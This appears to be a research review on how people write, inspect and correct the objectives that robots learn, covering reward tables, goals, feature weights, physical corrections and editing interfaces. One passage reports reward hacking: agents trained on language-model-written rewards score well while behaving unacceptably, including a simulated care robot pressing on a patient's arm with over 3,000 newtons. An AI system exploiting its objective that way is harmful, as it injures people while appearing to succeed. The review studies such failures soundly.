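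Only one of the 21 correct reward tables in the main study was as short as it could be. Sixteen had more non-zero scores than necessary. The extra scores do no harm in the original task, but they may act as spurious features in a new situation. The remaining four tables allowed other behaviour to score just as well as the behaviour in the video, so they left the objective partly unspecified, much as demonstrations can leave a weight undetermined.

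Rewards took more effort to write than goals. Participants spent an average of 149 seconds on a reward and 82 on a goal, and rated the mental demand at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals. Thirteen of the 15 found goals easier to write. They also appear to have felt more successful with goals, rating their performance at 14.2 out of 20 for goals and 10.2 for rewards. Yet in the same study they got only 18 per cent of the goals right, compared with 47 per cent of the rewards. The type of objective people find more natural to write may therefore not be the one they are more likely to get right.

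The prediction task was easier than that of Lee and colleagues, whose participants had to draw the robot's path themselves, and this may explain why the results look much better. Participants here only had to pick the right video out of three, so guessing would have been right 33 per cent of the time. There were also so few facts and actions that they could check the whole table.

Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The tasks involved no chance, participants could take in every fact at a glance, and the samples were small. Some participants were also not complete novices. Of the 15 in the main study, seven had taken a computer science course and five a course in AI.

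### Practitioners also write faulty rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested 30 people who knew reinforcement learning from research or an in-depth course. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. They had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should eat as often as possible in 200 moves. It can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each move.

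Participants wrote the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of the agent being hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. A simple reward of 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked, but 53 per cent of participants submitted a reward that scored some other behaviour higher than the one they wanted.

Most participants (83 per cent) set the rewards by asking how good each situation was. One reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, and that thirst is worse than hunger. This participant chose rewards of 1 for neither, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. These rewards rank the situations sensibly, but Booth and colleagues found that an agent gets the most reward by standing at the water and drinking for ever.

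A rough calculation shows why. If the food is nine moves from the water, the agent has only a 39 per cent chance (0.9 to the ninth power) of reaching it before becoming thirsty. Even if it does, it earns about 2.7 on the way, perhaps 10 from ten meals before thirst sets in, and −9 on the way back, when it is both hungry and thirsty. That comes to 3.7 over 28 moves. An agent that stays at the water and goes hungry earns 0.3 per move, or 8.4 over the same 28 moves. The participant chose 0.3 to indicate that hunger alone is not so bad, but it rewarded the agent for never eating. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time.

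The layout also mattered, with 83 per cent of the submitted rewards leading to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty worked in the easier layout but left the agent permanently hungry in the harder one. Booth and colleagues argue that a written reward is better treated as evidence of what its author wants than as a complete statement of it. Proposals to let people design one reward per environment are based on the same idea.

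Practitioners also made the mistake of tuning their rewards to one algorithm. Each tried about four rewards and kept the one that seemed to train the best agent. Booth and colleagues reran all these rewards with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had dropped a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. In one case, an agent trained on the dropped reward was fed for about 138,000 moves during training, compared with about 1,000 for an agent trained with the same algorithm on the submitted reward.

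The researchers found the same dependence in an experiment without people. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the grid task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. Then they changed how much the agents valued future reward and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A user who adjusts an objective by watching the result may be fitting it to the robot's current software, and an update could undo the work. A robot that calculates the best path directly, like the cup-carrying arm described earlier, should be less affected than one that learns by trial and error.

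Training in reinforcement learning does not seem to stop people from rewarding more than the final aim. Nearly all the practitioners (97 per cent) did so, although any of the available algorithms could have learned from a reward for that aim alone. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that 10 of 11 people who tuned a reward for a simulated moon lander also chose to reward progress along the way. Ayalew's participants did something similar when they wrote a goal for each step.

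### Why the success rates differ

The results of the two studies of mostly untrained people seem to conflict. Ayalew and colleagues hid the numbers because they expected them to overwhelm users, but people still made more mistakes with goals than with step-by-step instructions. Rani and colleagues showed people the numbers, and people did at least as well with numbers as with goals. People wrote correct goals 60 per cent of the time in one study and 18 per cent of the time in the main part of the other.

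Part of the difference comes from how the researchers judged correctness. In the home-robot study, they ran each program and checked where everything ended up. Rani and colleagues ran only the rewards, and compared the goals with a list of facts that should be true at the end. A single wrong fact was therefore enough to fail a goal, while a reward table with some odd scores could pass as long as the robot behaved as it did in the video. Under their formal definition, even a table full of zeros is a correct reward because it makes every behaviour equally good, though they would class it as underspecified. A fairer comparison would judge goals and rewards in the same way.

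The tasks differed too. A home-robot program often had to work wherever the toy or the person happened to be, while the reward tables had to reproduce one video with a fixed start. This difference can matter a lot. The practitioners' success rate fell from 83 to 47 per cent when the food moved to the opposite corner, and the reward tables might also have done worse if the researchers had moved the suitcase. Rani and colleagues also note that their agents could not get stuck in loops. This made it safer to reward an intermediate step, because the agent could not keep repeating it for points the way the drinking agent did.

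The interfaces helped people in different ways. In the home-robot study, participants read a description of the task, wrote a program and could run it before submitting. In the other study, participants watched a video of the finished behaviour and then described it. The video showed them what to aim for, but it also showed every intermediate step, which may have encouraged them to include those steps in their goals. The home robot's limited sensing added a difficulty that the small table tasks did not have.

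So we can't infer much from the percentages about how well people write objectives in general. The errors were more consistent across the two studies. In both, people listed the stages of a job as goals, in blocks in one study and as facts in the other. The studies had no shared interface or task that could explain this error, so it is a more dependable finding than the percentages. A designer can also act on it, for example by marking which conditions must still hold at the end.

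### Leaving the writing to a language model

A user might ask a language model to write the objective. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes systems in which a model writes a reward as code, trains an agent on it and revises the code based on the results. Such rewards typically do far better on benchmarks than those written by people, but agents that score well can still behave unacceptably. In one simulated care task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. When two of the researchers rated videos of the trained agents, 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings for simulated humanoid robots were the lowest possible. Some of these robots flailed wildly instead of walking or crawling.

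Describing the intended reward to a language model may help less than users hope. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked a language model for rewards in simulated epidemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway driving. When given a very detailed description, the model often wrote a reward no closer to the intended one than the reward it wrote with no description. They got better results when language models proposed a short list of features and an algorithm then learned the weights from choices between imagined outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long lockdown or more cases under a looser one.

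No users took part in that experiment; simulated preferences or another language model supplied the choices. But the method produces a weighted list of named features, which a user could open and edit. Language models may therefore do much of the writing while somebody still has to judge the result.

### From writing to editing

Participants in the three main studies started from an empty screen or table that they knew they had to fill. None of them received an objective that a robot had learned from demonstrations. Editing a learned objective is easier in one way, because the features are already there, and forgetting them was the most common error with the fuller home-robot interface. But it is also harder, because writers know why they included each entry, while editors have to work out what the robot's entries mean and whether any are wrong. High success rates in writing therefore would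 not show that people can find a fault in a learned objective, and low rates would not show that they would fail at a simple edit, such as deleting a wooden bowl from the list.

The studies do say something about what happens when an editor adds an entry. Take the cup-carrying robot with w = 2, which follows path B. Suppose the user wants the cup kept level and adds a reward of 1.5 for each unit of distance that the robot carries it upright. If the cup stays upright on every path, the totals change as follows:

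| Path | Penalty before the edit | Reward for upright carrying | New total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| B | 15 | 19.5 | −4.5 |
| C | 20 | 30 | −10 |

The robot now takes path C, the longest, because every extra unit of distance adds 1.5 to the reward and subtracts only 1. The user has made the same mistake as the practitioner whose agent never left the water. A penalty for tilting the cup would have expressed the same wish without rewarding longer paths. Lowering an existing weight is less likely to cause this kind of mistake, so the errors people make when writing objectives are more relevant to adding features than to adjusting existing ones.

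The practitioners also edited rewards, though these were their own. They could train an agent, watch it and change the numbers, and half of them named a specific fault before making at least one of their changes. Some of their reasoning was careful. For example, one participant noticed that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was discouraging the agent from leaving the water. Yet most of those whose results the researchers could compare ended with a reward that did worse, under at least one standard algorithm, than one they had already tried. Feedback from a running agent did not reliably lead trained people to a better objective, so it would be optimistic to assume it will for a user at home.

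In *Supporting End Users in Defining Reinforcement-Learning Problems for Human-Robot Interactions*, Zhao, Littman and colleagues proposed a tool that would let users choose states, actions and rewards from a menu, accept or reject suggested changes, watch the robot learn, and then revise their choices. In their example, a shopkeeper sees that a robot walks away from customers who block its path, adds the option of politely asking them to move, and trains it again. The paper includes a plan for testing the tool but no results from users.

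## Can people find which feature is wrong?

A user who notices that a robot is misbehaving still has to work out which entry in its objective is responsible. People often get this wrong when they can only see the robot's behaviour. In the experiment that comes closest to testing this, participants who had just watched a rollout focused only on the wrong features in 9 of 24 cases. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, this happened in 1 of 24. People can also say which features matter for a familiar task, as long as they understand what the features mean. But participants in these experiments gave demonstrations, pushed a robot's arm or answered questions, and none had to search a list of learned weights for a faulty entry.

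### How a robot can detect a neglected feature

A feature is underspecified when it is on the robot's list but the demonstrations don't determine its weight. Suppose a person teaching a robot to carry coffee concentrates on keeping the cup level and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The demonstrations look the same in both cases, so the robot cannot infer the right weight from them.

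Merker and colleagues built a method for finding such features. People tend to keep a feature fairly steady when they are attending to it, so wide variation between demonstrations suggests that nobody was. Here are two features measured in five invented demonstrations:

| Feature | Values (cm) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Distance from the laptop | 10, 15, 25, 35, 40 | 25 | 162.5 |

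The variance is the sum of the squared differences from the mean, divided by one less than the number of demonstrations. That is 2 ÷ 4 for height and 650 ÷ 4 for the laptop.

The laptop distance varies far more, but the arm may have more room to move sideways than up and down. The robot therefore needs a baseline for how much each feature varies. Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who cared about different features, covering every possible combination. They recorded each feature's variance when the demonstrator cared about it and when the demonstrator ignored it.

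Suppose a variance of 162.5 is ten times as likely from someone who ignores the laptop as from someone who cares about it. Suppose also that a variance of 0.5 is ten times as likely from someone who cares about height as from someone who ignores it. The robot can then compare every possible set of neglected features:

| Neglected features | Relative likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 1 = 1 | 8% |
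| Laptop distance only | 10 × 1 = 10 | 83% |
| Height only | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1% |
| Both | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 8% |

These probabilities assume the four possibilities were equally likely initially. The robot picks the most likely one, says it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that distance.

During a new demonstration, someone concentrating on the laptop may let the cup drift up and down, and a robot that pooled all the demonstrations could then underestimate how much height matters. The method therefore relies on the old demonstrations mainly for the features people seemed to attend to, and on the new ones mainly for the feature the robot named.

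Features that the user doesn't care about also vary widely, so the robot could waste questions on them. To prevent this, Merker and colleagues first had a language model remove any feature that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. They tested this in simulation by adding an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker to the four features that mattered, and the method still did at least as well as asking about random features. However, they told the language model to leave out any feature whose importance was unclear, so a user with an unusual concern, such as an heirloom bowl, might never be asked about it.

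Neglecting a feature does not always hurt the robot's performance. When the simulated demonstrators ignored height above the table, the robot still scored well from the start. Motions that suited the other three features could also suit height by chance.

### Naming the feature or watching the robot

The simulations could not show whether real people would make good use of the robot's questions, so Merker and colleagues ran a study with twelve people and a real robot arm. Participants rated their experience operating robots at 4.2 out of 7 on average, so they were not complete novices. They taught the robot by guiding its arm and never saw or changed a weight.

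The researchers told participants that the robot should keep a mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and people. Each participant then taught it under three conditions. In one, the robot simply requested demonstrations. In another, it first performed a rollout of what it had learned. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. In every condition, participants gave three demonstrations when the underspecified feature was distance from a person and three when it was distance from the laptop. They also reported which features they had emphasised, as Merker and colleagues show in the published version of the study:

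| Before the demonstrations | Change in reward | Emphasised only the underspecified feature | Emphasised it and others | Emphasised only others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Robot named the feature | +0.021 | 12 | 11 | 1 |

The counts are out of 24 because each of the twelve people did two tasks per condition. The change in reward measures how much better or worse the robot's preferred motions became by the true standard, as a share of the range between the worst and best motions in a test set. Naming the feature improved the result by about 2 per cent of that range, while the other two conditions made it slightly worse. The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant, but a rollout and no guidance did not differ significantly.

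Participants missed the underspecified feature more often after a rollout than after no guidance. The counts are small, but there is a plausible reason. Without guidance, most people tried to show the robot everything, so they usually emphasised the right feature along with others. After a rollout, they looked for a fault in that particular motion and often picked the wrong one. A single motion shows the arm's height, its tilt and its distance from every object at once, without indicating which of these the robot has failed to learn.

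Participants did not seem to favor the method that worked best, so a designer could not identify it by asking users which they liked. Five of the twelve preferred the rollout, five preferred hearing the name of the feature, and two preferred no guidance. One participant who liked the rollout said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". Workload ratings were also similar across the three conditions.

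The study leaves doubts about how well this would work at home. The named feature was always the right one because the researchers had chosen it in advance. A real robot would sometimes name the wrong feature, and participants followed the hint in 23 of 24 cases, so they might follow a wrong hint just as readily. They also had only four features to consider and knew that all four were important. An owner with a longer list would also have to judge whether each feature mattered.

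The improvement also depended on how the algorithm weighted the new demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues weighted all demonstrations equally, those that people gave after hearing the feature's name lowered the reward by 0.017, about as bad as the result in the other conditions. When they applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the conditions did not differ significantly, although naming the feature still produced the best result.

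Much of the benefit may therefore come from the robot having information about what the person was attending to, and less from the person giving a better demonstration. That benefit is real, because a robot that has named a feature has good reason to apply the weighting, whereas after a rollout the weighting would be a guess. But the experiment is weaker evidence that people correct a fault more skilfully once they know where it is.

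Participants changed their behaviour when the robot named the laptop, but they disagreed about how to respond. Some took the robot's uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and brought the arm closer than they had before. Others moved it as far away as they could. The standard deviation of the laptop feature, a measure of how much participants differed, was 0.062 with no guidance and 0.137 when the robot named the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour alongside the name. Someone editing a weight would face the same problem, because they could know that the laptop's weight is wrong without knowing whether to raise or lower it.

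### Which feature was the push meant to correct?

A user can correct a robot by pushing its arm while it is moving, instead of giving a new demonstration. Robots that learn from such corrections usually rely on assumptions about the people making them. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), one assumption is that people can accurately predict whether a correction is necessary. Even if they can, the robot still has to infer what the correction was about.

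That is difficult because a person who presses down on a robot's hand to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe a simple rule for learning from such a push:

new weight = old weight + step size × change in the feature

Suppose the robot's objective rewards closeness to the table and uprightness, both measured from 0 to 1. A push increases closeness by 0.4 and reduces uprightness by 0.1. With a step size of 1, the robot raises the weight on closeness by 0.4, as the person intended, but it also lowers the weight on uprightness by 0.1. This makes avoiding coffee spills less important in the robot's objective, and the person may have to push again to undo the change.

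In 2018, the same group proposed that the robot update only one weight at a time, the weight on the feature that the push changed most. In the example, the robot would change only the weight on closeness. But if a clumsier push increased closeness by 0.2 and reduced uprightness by 0.3, the robot would change only the weight on uprightness, which was already right, and leave the wrong weight on closeness as it was.

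In simulation, the rule helped when the person was clumsy. A simulated person who tended to pull the arm towards their own body had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 moments when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated only one. When the simulated person's corrections were perfect, the two robots behaved identically.

Losey and colleagues then tested the rule with twelve people at the University of California, Berkeley. Eleven had technical backgrounds, but none had used this robot before. They corrected a real robot arm by pushing it rather than editing its weights. In one task, the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants saw the robot's original motion and the desired one before they started, and the researchers told them which features the robot knew about and how it would interpret a push. This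 gave them much more help finding what was wrong than an owner would have at home.

When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time produced an objective significantly closer to the right one. When only the height weight was wrong, this method better preserved the weight on the cup's angle, but the robot ended up significantly further from the right height than one that updated every weight. This was possibly because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, and the robot then ignored the change in height. In both tasks, updating one weight at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants reported having to undo fewer mistakes. Their corrections did not take significantly less time or force.

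The mixed result matters for editing because one wrong weight on an otherwise correct list is the simplest fault an editor could face. A person who knows that the weight on height is wrong can change that entry and leave the angle alone, but they cannot reliably correct only the height by pushing the robot.

A person who pushes a robot may not know what it has learned from the push, either. In an earlier experiment by the same group, ten people with technical backgrounds compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that returned to its original motion after each push. The learning robot needed less correction, but participants did not find it more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push "it would seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. If the robot had reported which weight it changed, this participant could have checked whether it was the right one.

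### Moving the laptop and leaving the arm alone

Ngui and colleagues proposed FERRET, the alternative described earlier, in which the person corrects the scene while the robot repeats the same motion. From this correction, the robot learns which object matters and how strongly the feature applies at different positions.

In the researchers' system, a user wearing an extended-reality headset moves virtual objects instead of real ones, starting from an arrangement in which the unwanted feature is strong and ending with one in which it is weak. To teach "avoid the laptop", the user might start with the laptop under the arm's path and slide it away. The robot then learns a feature whose value falls at each step. Users can also change an object's properties, which no arm movement could express, for example by swapping an empty cup for a full one.

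The arm's motion stays the same, so its speed, posture and path length cannot explain the correction. In the test with a cup beside the laptop, where arm movements had failed, moving only the laptop let one of FERRET's models learn roughly the right feature. That model received each object's type and its position relative to the robot's hand as inputs. Two other models had to learn such relationships from the layout of the scene, and they marked too wide an area as one to avoid. An older method that had little information about the objects could not connect the correction to the laptop.

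Moving an object can still be ambiguous. If the user slides the laptop away from the arm, the laptop may also end up further from the cup, nearer the table's edge or closer to a person. The move identifies which object mattered, but the robot still has to infer which relationship the user wanted to change. Moving objects also cannot express a preference about the arm itself, such as moving more slowly. Ngui and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of correction as complementary.

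No users have yet shown that they would choose the right object to move, though the researchers plan to study how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. Someone who wrongly blames the laptop for a fault caused by the bowl would move the laptop, and the robot would learn from a clear correction to the wrong object.

### Comparing the scene with an altered one

A system can search for the cause of a failure itself and leave the user to judge whether that cause should matter. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people are poor at tracing a model's failure to one feature. In its example, a robot trained to fetch ceramic and metal mugs crashes into a coffee table when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner could reasonably blame the table or the mug's position, but the real cause is the mug's material.

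After a failure, the user demonstrates the correct behaviour once. The system then searches in simulation for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as the user did. It can change an object's colour or shape, or add or remove an object. For example, if the robot succeeds when the mug is changed to ceramic, the system shows the user both runs and asks whether the material should matter for the task.

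The method can be applied to the wooden bowl from the earlier example. The laptop weight was correct at w = 2, but a spurious penalty for the bowl added 6 to path B, and the robot took path A. The user demonstrates path B, and the system tries removing each object in turn:

| Scene | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop and bowl | 18 | 21 | 20 | A |
| Laptop removed | 10 | 19 | 20 | A |
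| Bowl removed | 18 | 15 | 20 | B |

The robot takes the user's path only when the bowl is removed. A user who sees this is much less likely to blame the laptop. They then only have to decide whether the bowl should affect the route, which takes no knowledge of weights.

The robots in this experiment were neural networks that learned to act directly from images, and they had no list of weights for users to correct. If the user says that a feature is irrelevant, the system makes copies of the user's demonstration with that feature changed in every way it knows, such as a mug in each available material, and trains the robot on all of them. If the user says that the feature is relevant, the system has only the single demonstration to learn from. If the robot had a readable objective, the system could respond to an answer of "irrelevant" by deleting the spurious entry.

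Peng and colleagues tested the method with human users on three simulated tasks: moving to a goal, unlocking a door to reach one, and manipulating objects. The users gave demonstrations and feedback, and the altered scenes helped them identify irrelevant features significantly more accurately. The robots also needed fewer demonstrations, so correcting them took less effort. These results are encouraging because explanations of image and text models have often failed to reveal spurious features to people. But the researchers assigned the aims, such as "go to any goal" or "go to the yellow goal", which made relevance easier to judge than it might be for a preference users had never put into words.

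The search can also find only causes that the system can change. Peng and colleagues had to supply a list of object properties and a way to edit images to match. They included cases where the real change, such as a goal in a different corner, was not on the list. In those cases, the system could not offer an altered scene that explained the failure. A user would at least learn that the listed properties probably did not cause it.

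### Asking people which features matter

A robot can also skip the demonstration and ask its user directly whether a feature matters. People naturally learn tasks this way. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) had twelve people learn four unfamiliar tasks from pairs of short videos. The tasks were abstract versions of everyday jobs, such as making a sandwich or sorting laundry, so that participants could not rely on common sense. They could ask the experimenter as many questions as they liked, and asked about 41 each.

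Of these questions, 82 per cent were about features of the task, 14 per cent asked whether an action was correct, and only 4 per cent requested another demonstration. Of the questions about features, 28 per cent asked whether something mattered, as in "Does the way in which I grasp this matter?" Another 35 per cent asked whether a feature had to have a certain value, and 27 per cent whether it was allowed to have one. The remaining 10 per cent were open-ended questions about what values were possible. People therefore seem to want to know both which features matter and how far each can vary, and a single weight does not specify those limits.

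In a second experiment, people taught skills to a humanoid robot that asked them questions. Georgia Tech, where researchers Cakmak and Thomaz worked, reported that 72 per cent of participants considered questions about features the smartest. But Cakmak and Thomaz found that yes-or-no questions about whether the robot had performed the skill correctly were the easiest to answer. Neither result shows whether participants answered the questions about features correctly.

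*Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration* (Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz, 2018) tested that more directly. The researchers recruited 30 people on the Georgia Tech campus to help a robot sort groceries into produce, snacks, cans and jars, and drinks. The robot could measure 84 features, from an object's colour to the angles of the robot's own joints. Ten participants selected the features they thought would be useful, and ten crossed out the ones the robot should ignore. The other ten chose three example objects from each group, from which an algorithm inferred the useful features, and then also selected or crossed out features themselves. The researchers trained the robot on photographs of groceries using each person's choices, then measured how accurately it sorted 1,000 new images.

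With 12 training examples, the features people selected led to significantly better sorting than the features an algorithm chose. They also did better than features inferred from example objects people chose, although the researchers had expected people to be better at choosing examples than features. With 100 training examples, people's selections and the best algorithm did about equally well. A home robot will usually have few demonstrations, which is when a user's knowledge should be most valuable.

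Bullard and colleagues found that selecting useful features worked significantly better than crossing out useless ones, with both 12 and 100 examples. They did not establish why, but the result suggests an alternative to the obvious design, in which users delete spurious features from the robot's list. Users could instead first choose what matters from a neutral list, and the software would then highlight any learned feature they left out. Nobody in the experiment was correcting an existing objective, so a designer would have to test whether the advantage carries over.

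The grocery task was also easier in one way than finding a fault in the coffee task. By a count of the researchers' list, only 14 of the 84 features described the object's own colour, size, shape, texture or weight. Most of the rest described where things were or how the robot was positioned, and a person could dismiss many of them with common sense. In the coffee task, distance from the laptop, height above the table and uprightness all sound reasonable. A spurious feature that passes a designer's checks is likely to sound reasonable too.

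People also have to understand the features' names. In a follow-up survey, Bullard and colleagues asked 48 people to tick the useful features for three tasks, then compared the features that at least half of them chose with those that earlier researchers had found effective. The lists were close for playing the video game Pac-Man, where the features included the number of ghosts, and for steering a robot through a crowd. They did not match well for a firefighting robot that had to tell fire from smoke and reflections in thermal images. The effective features for that task included the skewness and entropy of the pixel intensities, which mean little to most people. Users could inspect a learned objective built from features like these, but few could say which one was wrong.

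### When the right feature has the wrong weight

A robot can't find every fault by asking whether a feature matters. For example, if the user's trade-off corresponds to w = 5 but the robot has learned w = 2, the user will still say yes when asked whether distance to the laptop matters. The robot's objective already includes that feature, so the weight stays at 2.

Measuring the variation between demonstrations may not help either. If the user demonstrates path B five times on the same table, closeness to the laptop is 1 every time, so its variance is zero. The robot would probably infer that the user had attended carefully to the laptop, although these demonstrations would barely help it choose between weights such as 2 and 4. Merker and colleagues designed their method to detect inattention, but here the user was attentive and the table never changed.

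Removing objects fails in a similar way when a wrong weight does affect the route. At w = 0.5, the robot takes path A when the user wants B. If the system removes the laptop, the robot still takes A, because A is the shortest path. No object on the table is irrelevant, so removing objects would not produce the right behaviour.

A question about how much the laptop matters would work better. The robot could show the user whose trade-off is 5 the direct path and the detour from the earlier example in which somebody moves the laptop. The two routes are equally good when w is 3. If the user prefers the detour, w must be above 3, so the robot's value of 2 is too low. The user can reveal this fault without finding the entry or knowing its number, but the robot has to choose two routes that the user's weight and its own weight rank differently.

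## Can people repair a robot's behaviour by editing what it has learned?

People can repair some of what a robot has learned when a screen shows it to them. In small studies, novices used such a screen to teach a robot to move dishes and blocks, and people with technical backgrounds corrected a faulty plan for assembling a chair. People were more likely to leave a mistake uncorrected if it had no effect until somebody moved an object, as is true of many faults in learned objectives. A limited search found no study in which novices changed learned reward weights directly. The closest evidence comes from edits to poses, assembly plans, limits on movement and styles.

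### Poses and the objects they follow

In *Robot Programming by Demonstration with Interactive Action Visualizations* (2014), Alexandrova, Cakmak and colleagues tested an editor for a two-armed robot. The user demonstrates a task once by moving the arms and saving each important pose with a voice command. For each pose, the robot stores the position and angle of its gripper, whether the gripper is open, and the reference point from which it measures the position. The reference point is the nearest object, or the robot's base if no object is close enough.

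The choice of reference matters only once an object moves. Suppose a plate starts 30 cm from the robot's base and the user shows the robot how to put it down at 50 cm. The robot could store the destination as "50 cm from my base" or "20 cm beyond where the plate started". Both versions work if the plate starts at 30 cm again. If it starts at 40 cm, the robot will put it down at 50 cm using the first version and at 60 cm using the second.

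The screen shows each pose as an orange gripper, with a yellow arrow to the object it follows and numbered lines showing the order of the poses. Users can drag or rotate a pose, delete it, choose a different reference from a menu, or remove an object from the robot's list.

Ten people aged 19 to 26 from a university campus, all novices with the system, watched a researcher program an example and then programmed three tasks. They could demonstrate and edit until they were satisfied. All ten got the robot to do all three tasks, in an average of 31 minutes compared with 9 for an expert. The researchers then ran every program in five new arrangements:

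| Task | Novices' average successes (out of 5) | Expert's successes (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Move a sponge to a fixed spot | 4.0 | 4 |
| Steady a plate with one hand and pick it up with the other | 2.8 | 5 |
| Drop three blocks into a box | 3.9 | 4 |

The novices' programs worked in 107 of the 150 tests, or 71 per cent. One person's plate program had worked in the original arrangement but failed in all five new ones.

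The most common reason for poor results was a pose that moved with an object when it should have stayed fixed. In two participants' programs, for example, the plate's destination depended on where the plate started. They could have fixed this by choosing a different reference from the menu, but they had tested their programs in only one arrangement, where the error had no effect. The researchers had not asked for programs that would work in other arrangements. So the result is better evidence that people easily overlook such errors than that they cannot correct them.

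Participants reported using the display most, deleting poses second most, and the other editing tools less. Most needed more than one attempt at the tasks, and they often started again instead of repairing what they had. Alexandrova and colleagues think the display helped mainly by showing people how the robot stored a task, so that they gave better demonstrations. For instance, someone who wanted a fixed position could move the arm well away from every object before saving the pose. That explanation is plausible, but the study had no comparison group without the display.

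When the researchers programmed 12 tasks themselves, the robot succeeded in 83 per cent of trials, and all the failures came from errors in locating objects rather than from the program. A user who saw the robot miss its grasp might blame the program and drag a correct pose to the wrong place.

Later work tried to reduce the burden on the user. In *Robot Programming by Demonstration with Crowdsourced Action Fixes*, Forbes, Chung and colleagues (2014) had the robot search for arrangements in which a demonstrated action would fail, then ask other people to fix the action on screen for those arrangements. They tested this with 31 local crowd workers. The search finds failures that the original user has not yet met, which addresses the problem of testing in only one arrangement. RoboFlow, a visual programming language by Alexandrova, Tatlock and Cakmak, added branches and loops and, to prevent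 errors, restricted what users could write.

### Correcting an inferred assembly plan

In the pose editor, the robot mostly recorded what the user did. In *Robot Programming from Demonstration, Feedback and Transfer*, Mollard, Munzer and colleagues (2015) instead gave people something to edit that software had inferred, often wrongly. Cameras tracked the parts of a chair while a person assembled it three times. The software detected when two parts began to move together and recorded the position and angle of one relative to the other as a constraint. It then grouped similar constraints across the demonstrations and worked out an order for the steps.

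The screen showed the constraints in three dimensions, with their numerical values, and the plan as a series of snapshots. Users could adjust a constraint, assign it to different parts, add a missing one or change the order. They could then watch a simulated robot try the plan. If a part was more than 15 mm or 20 degrees out of place, it fell.

Fourteen people with technical backgrounds took part, most of them without much experience of real robots or design software. After 20 minutes of training, they corrected the plans that the software had learned from their own demonstrations:

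| Average for the chair | Learned from demonstrations | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the plan (5 needed) | 3.5 | 5 |
| Constraints on the wrong parts | 0.29 | 0 |
| Position error | 25 mm | 8.8 mm |
| Angle error | 10.2° | 4.3° |

Every participant ended with a complete plan that worked in simulation. This is the clearest case of people repairing something a robot system had inferred, and the repairs covered missing steps as well as wrong numbers. But participants had to keep trying until the simulated chair held together, and they could see parts fall when something was wrong. They also knew what a finished chair looks like. Someone deciding how far a cup should stay from a laptop has no such target, and nothing falls over if the weight given to that distance is slightly wrong. Even for the chair, Mollard and colleagues say that a real robot would need cameras to guide the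 final placement.

At least for assembly, correcting an imperfect plan was easier than writing a new one. When the same people built a chair plan from scratch on the screen, they took a median of 12.9 minutes and 153 clicks, compared with 6.3 minutes and 81 clicks when they started from the learned plan. These times exclude the three demonstrations, which took about a minute each, so starting from the learned plan still looks faster. For a bench, participants took 4.6 minutes when they started from a corrected chair plan and 8.7 minutes when they started from nothing.

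### Limits drawn over the workspace

*ARC-LfD* (2021), by Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, uses an augmented reality headset to draw the robot's plan over the real table, so the user doesn't have to match a picture on a screen to the table. After several demonstrations, the user sees the path the robot has learned as a trail of virtual grippers, and can add three types of limit. A flat plane sets a height that the gripper must stay above or below, a cone and fan show how far it may tilt, and a cylinder marks the area it must stay over. Any virtual gripper that breaks a limit turns red.

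The user chooses which parts of the motion a limit applies to and sends the limit to the robot. For each of those parts, the robot has learned a range of poses from the demonstrations. It draws poses from that range, throws away those that break the limit, and learns a new range from the rest. The headset then shows the revised path.

This works best when the demonstrations already contain some of what the user wants. Suppose the learned heights at one point follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the user sets a minimum of 25 cm, about 16 per cent of the poses pass, but at 40 cm only about 3 in 100,000 do, which leaves the robot almost nothing to learn from. In the headset, raising the plane to 40 cm would look just as easy as raising it to 25 cm.

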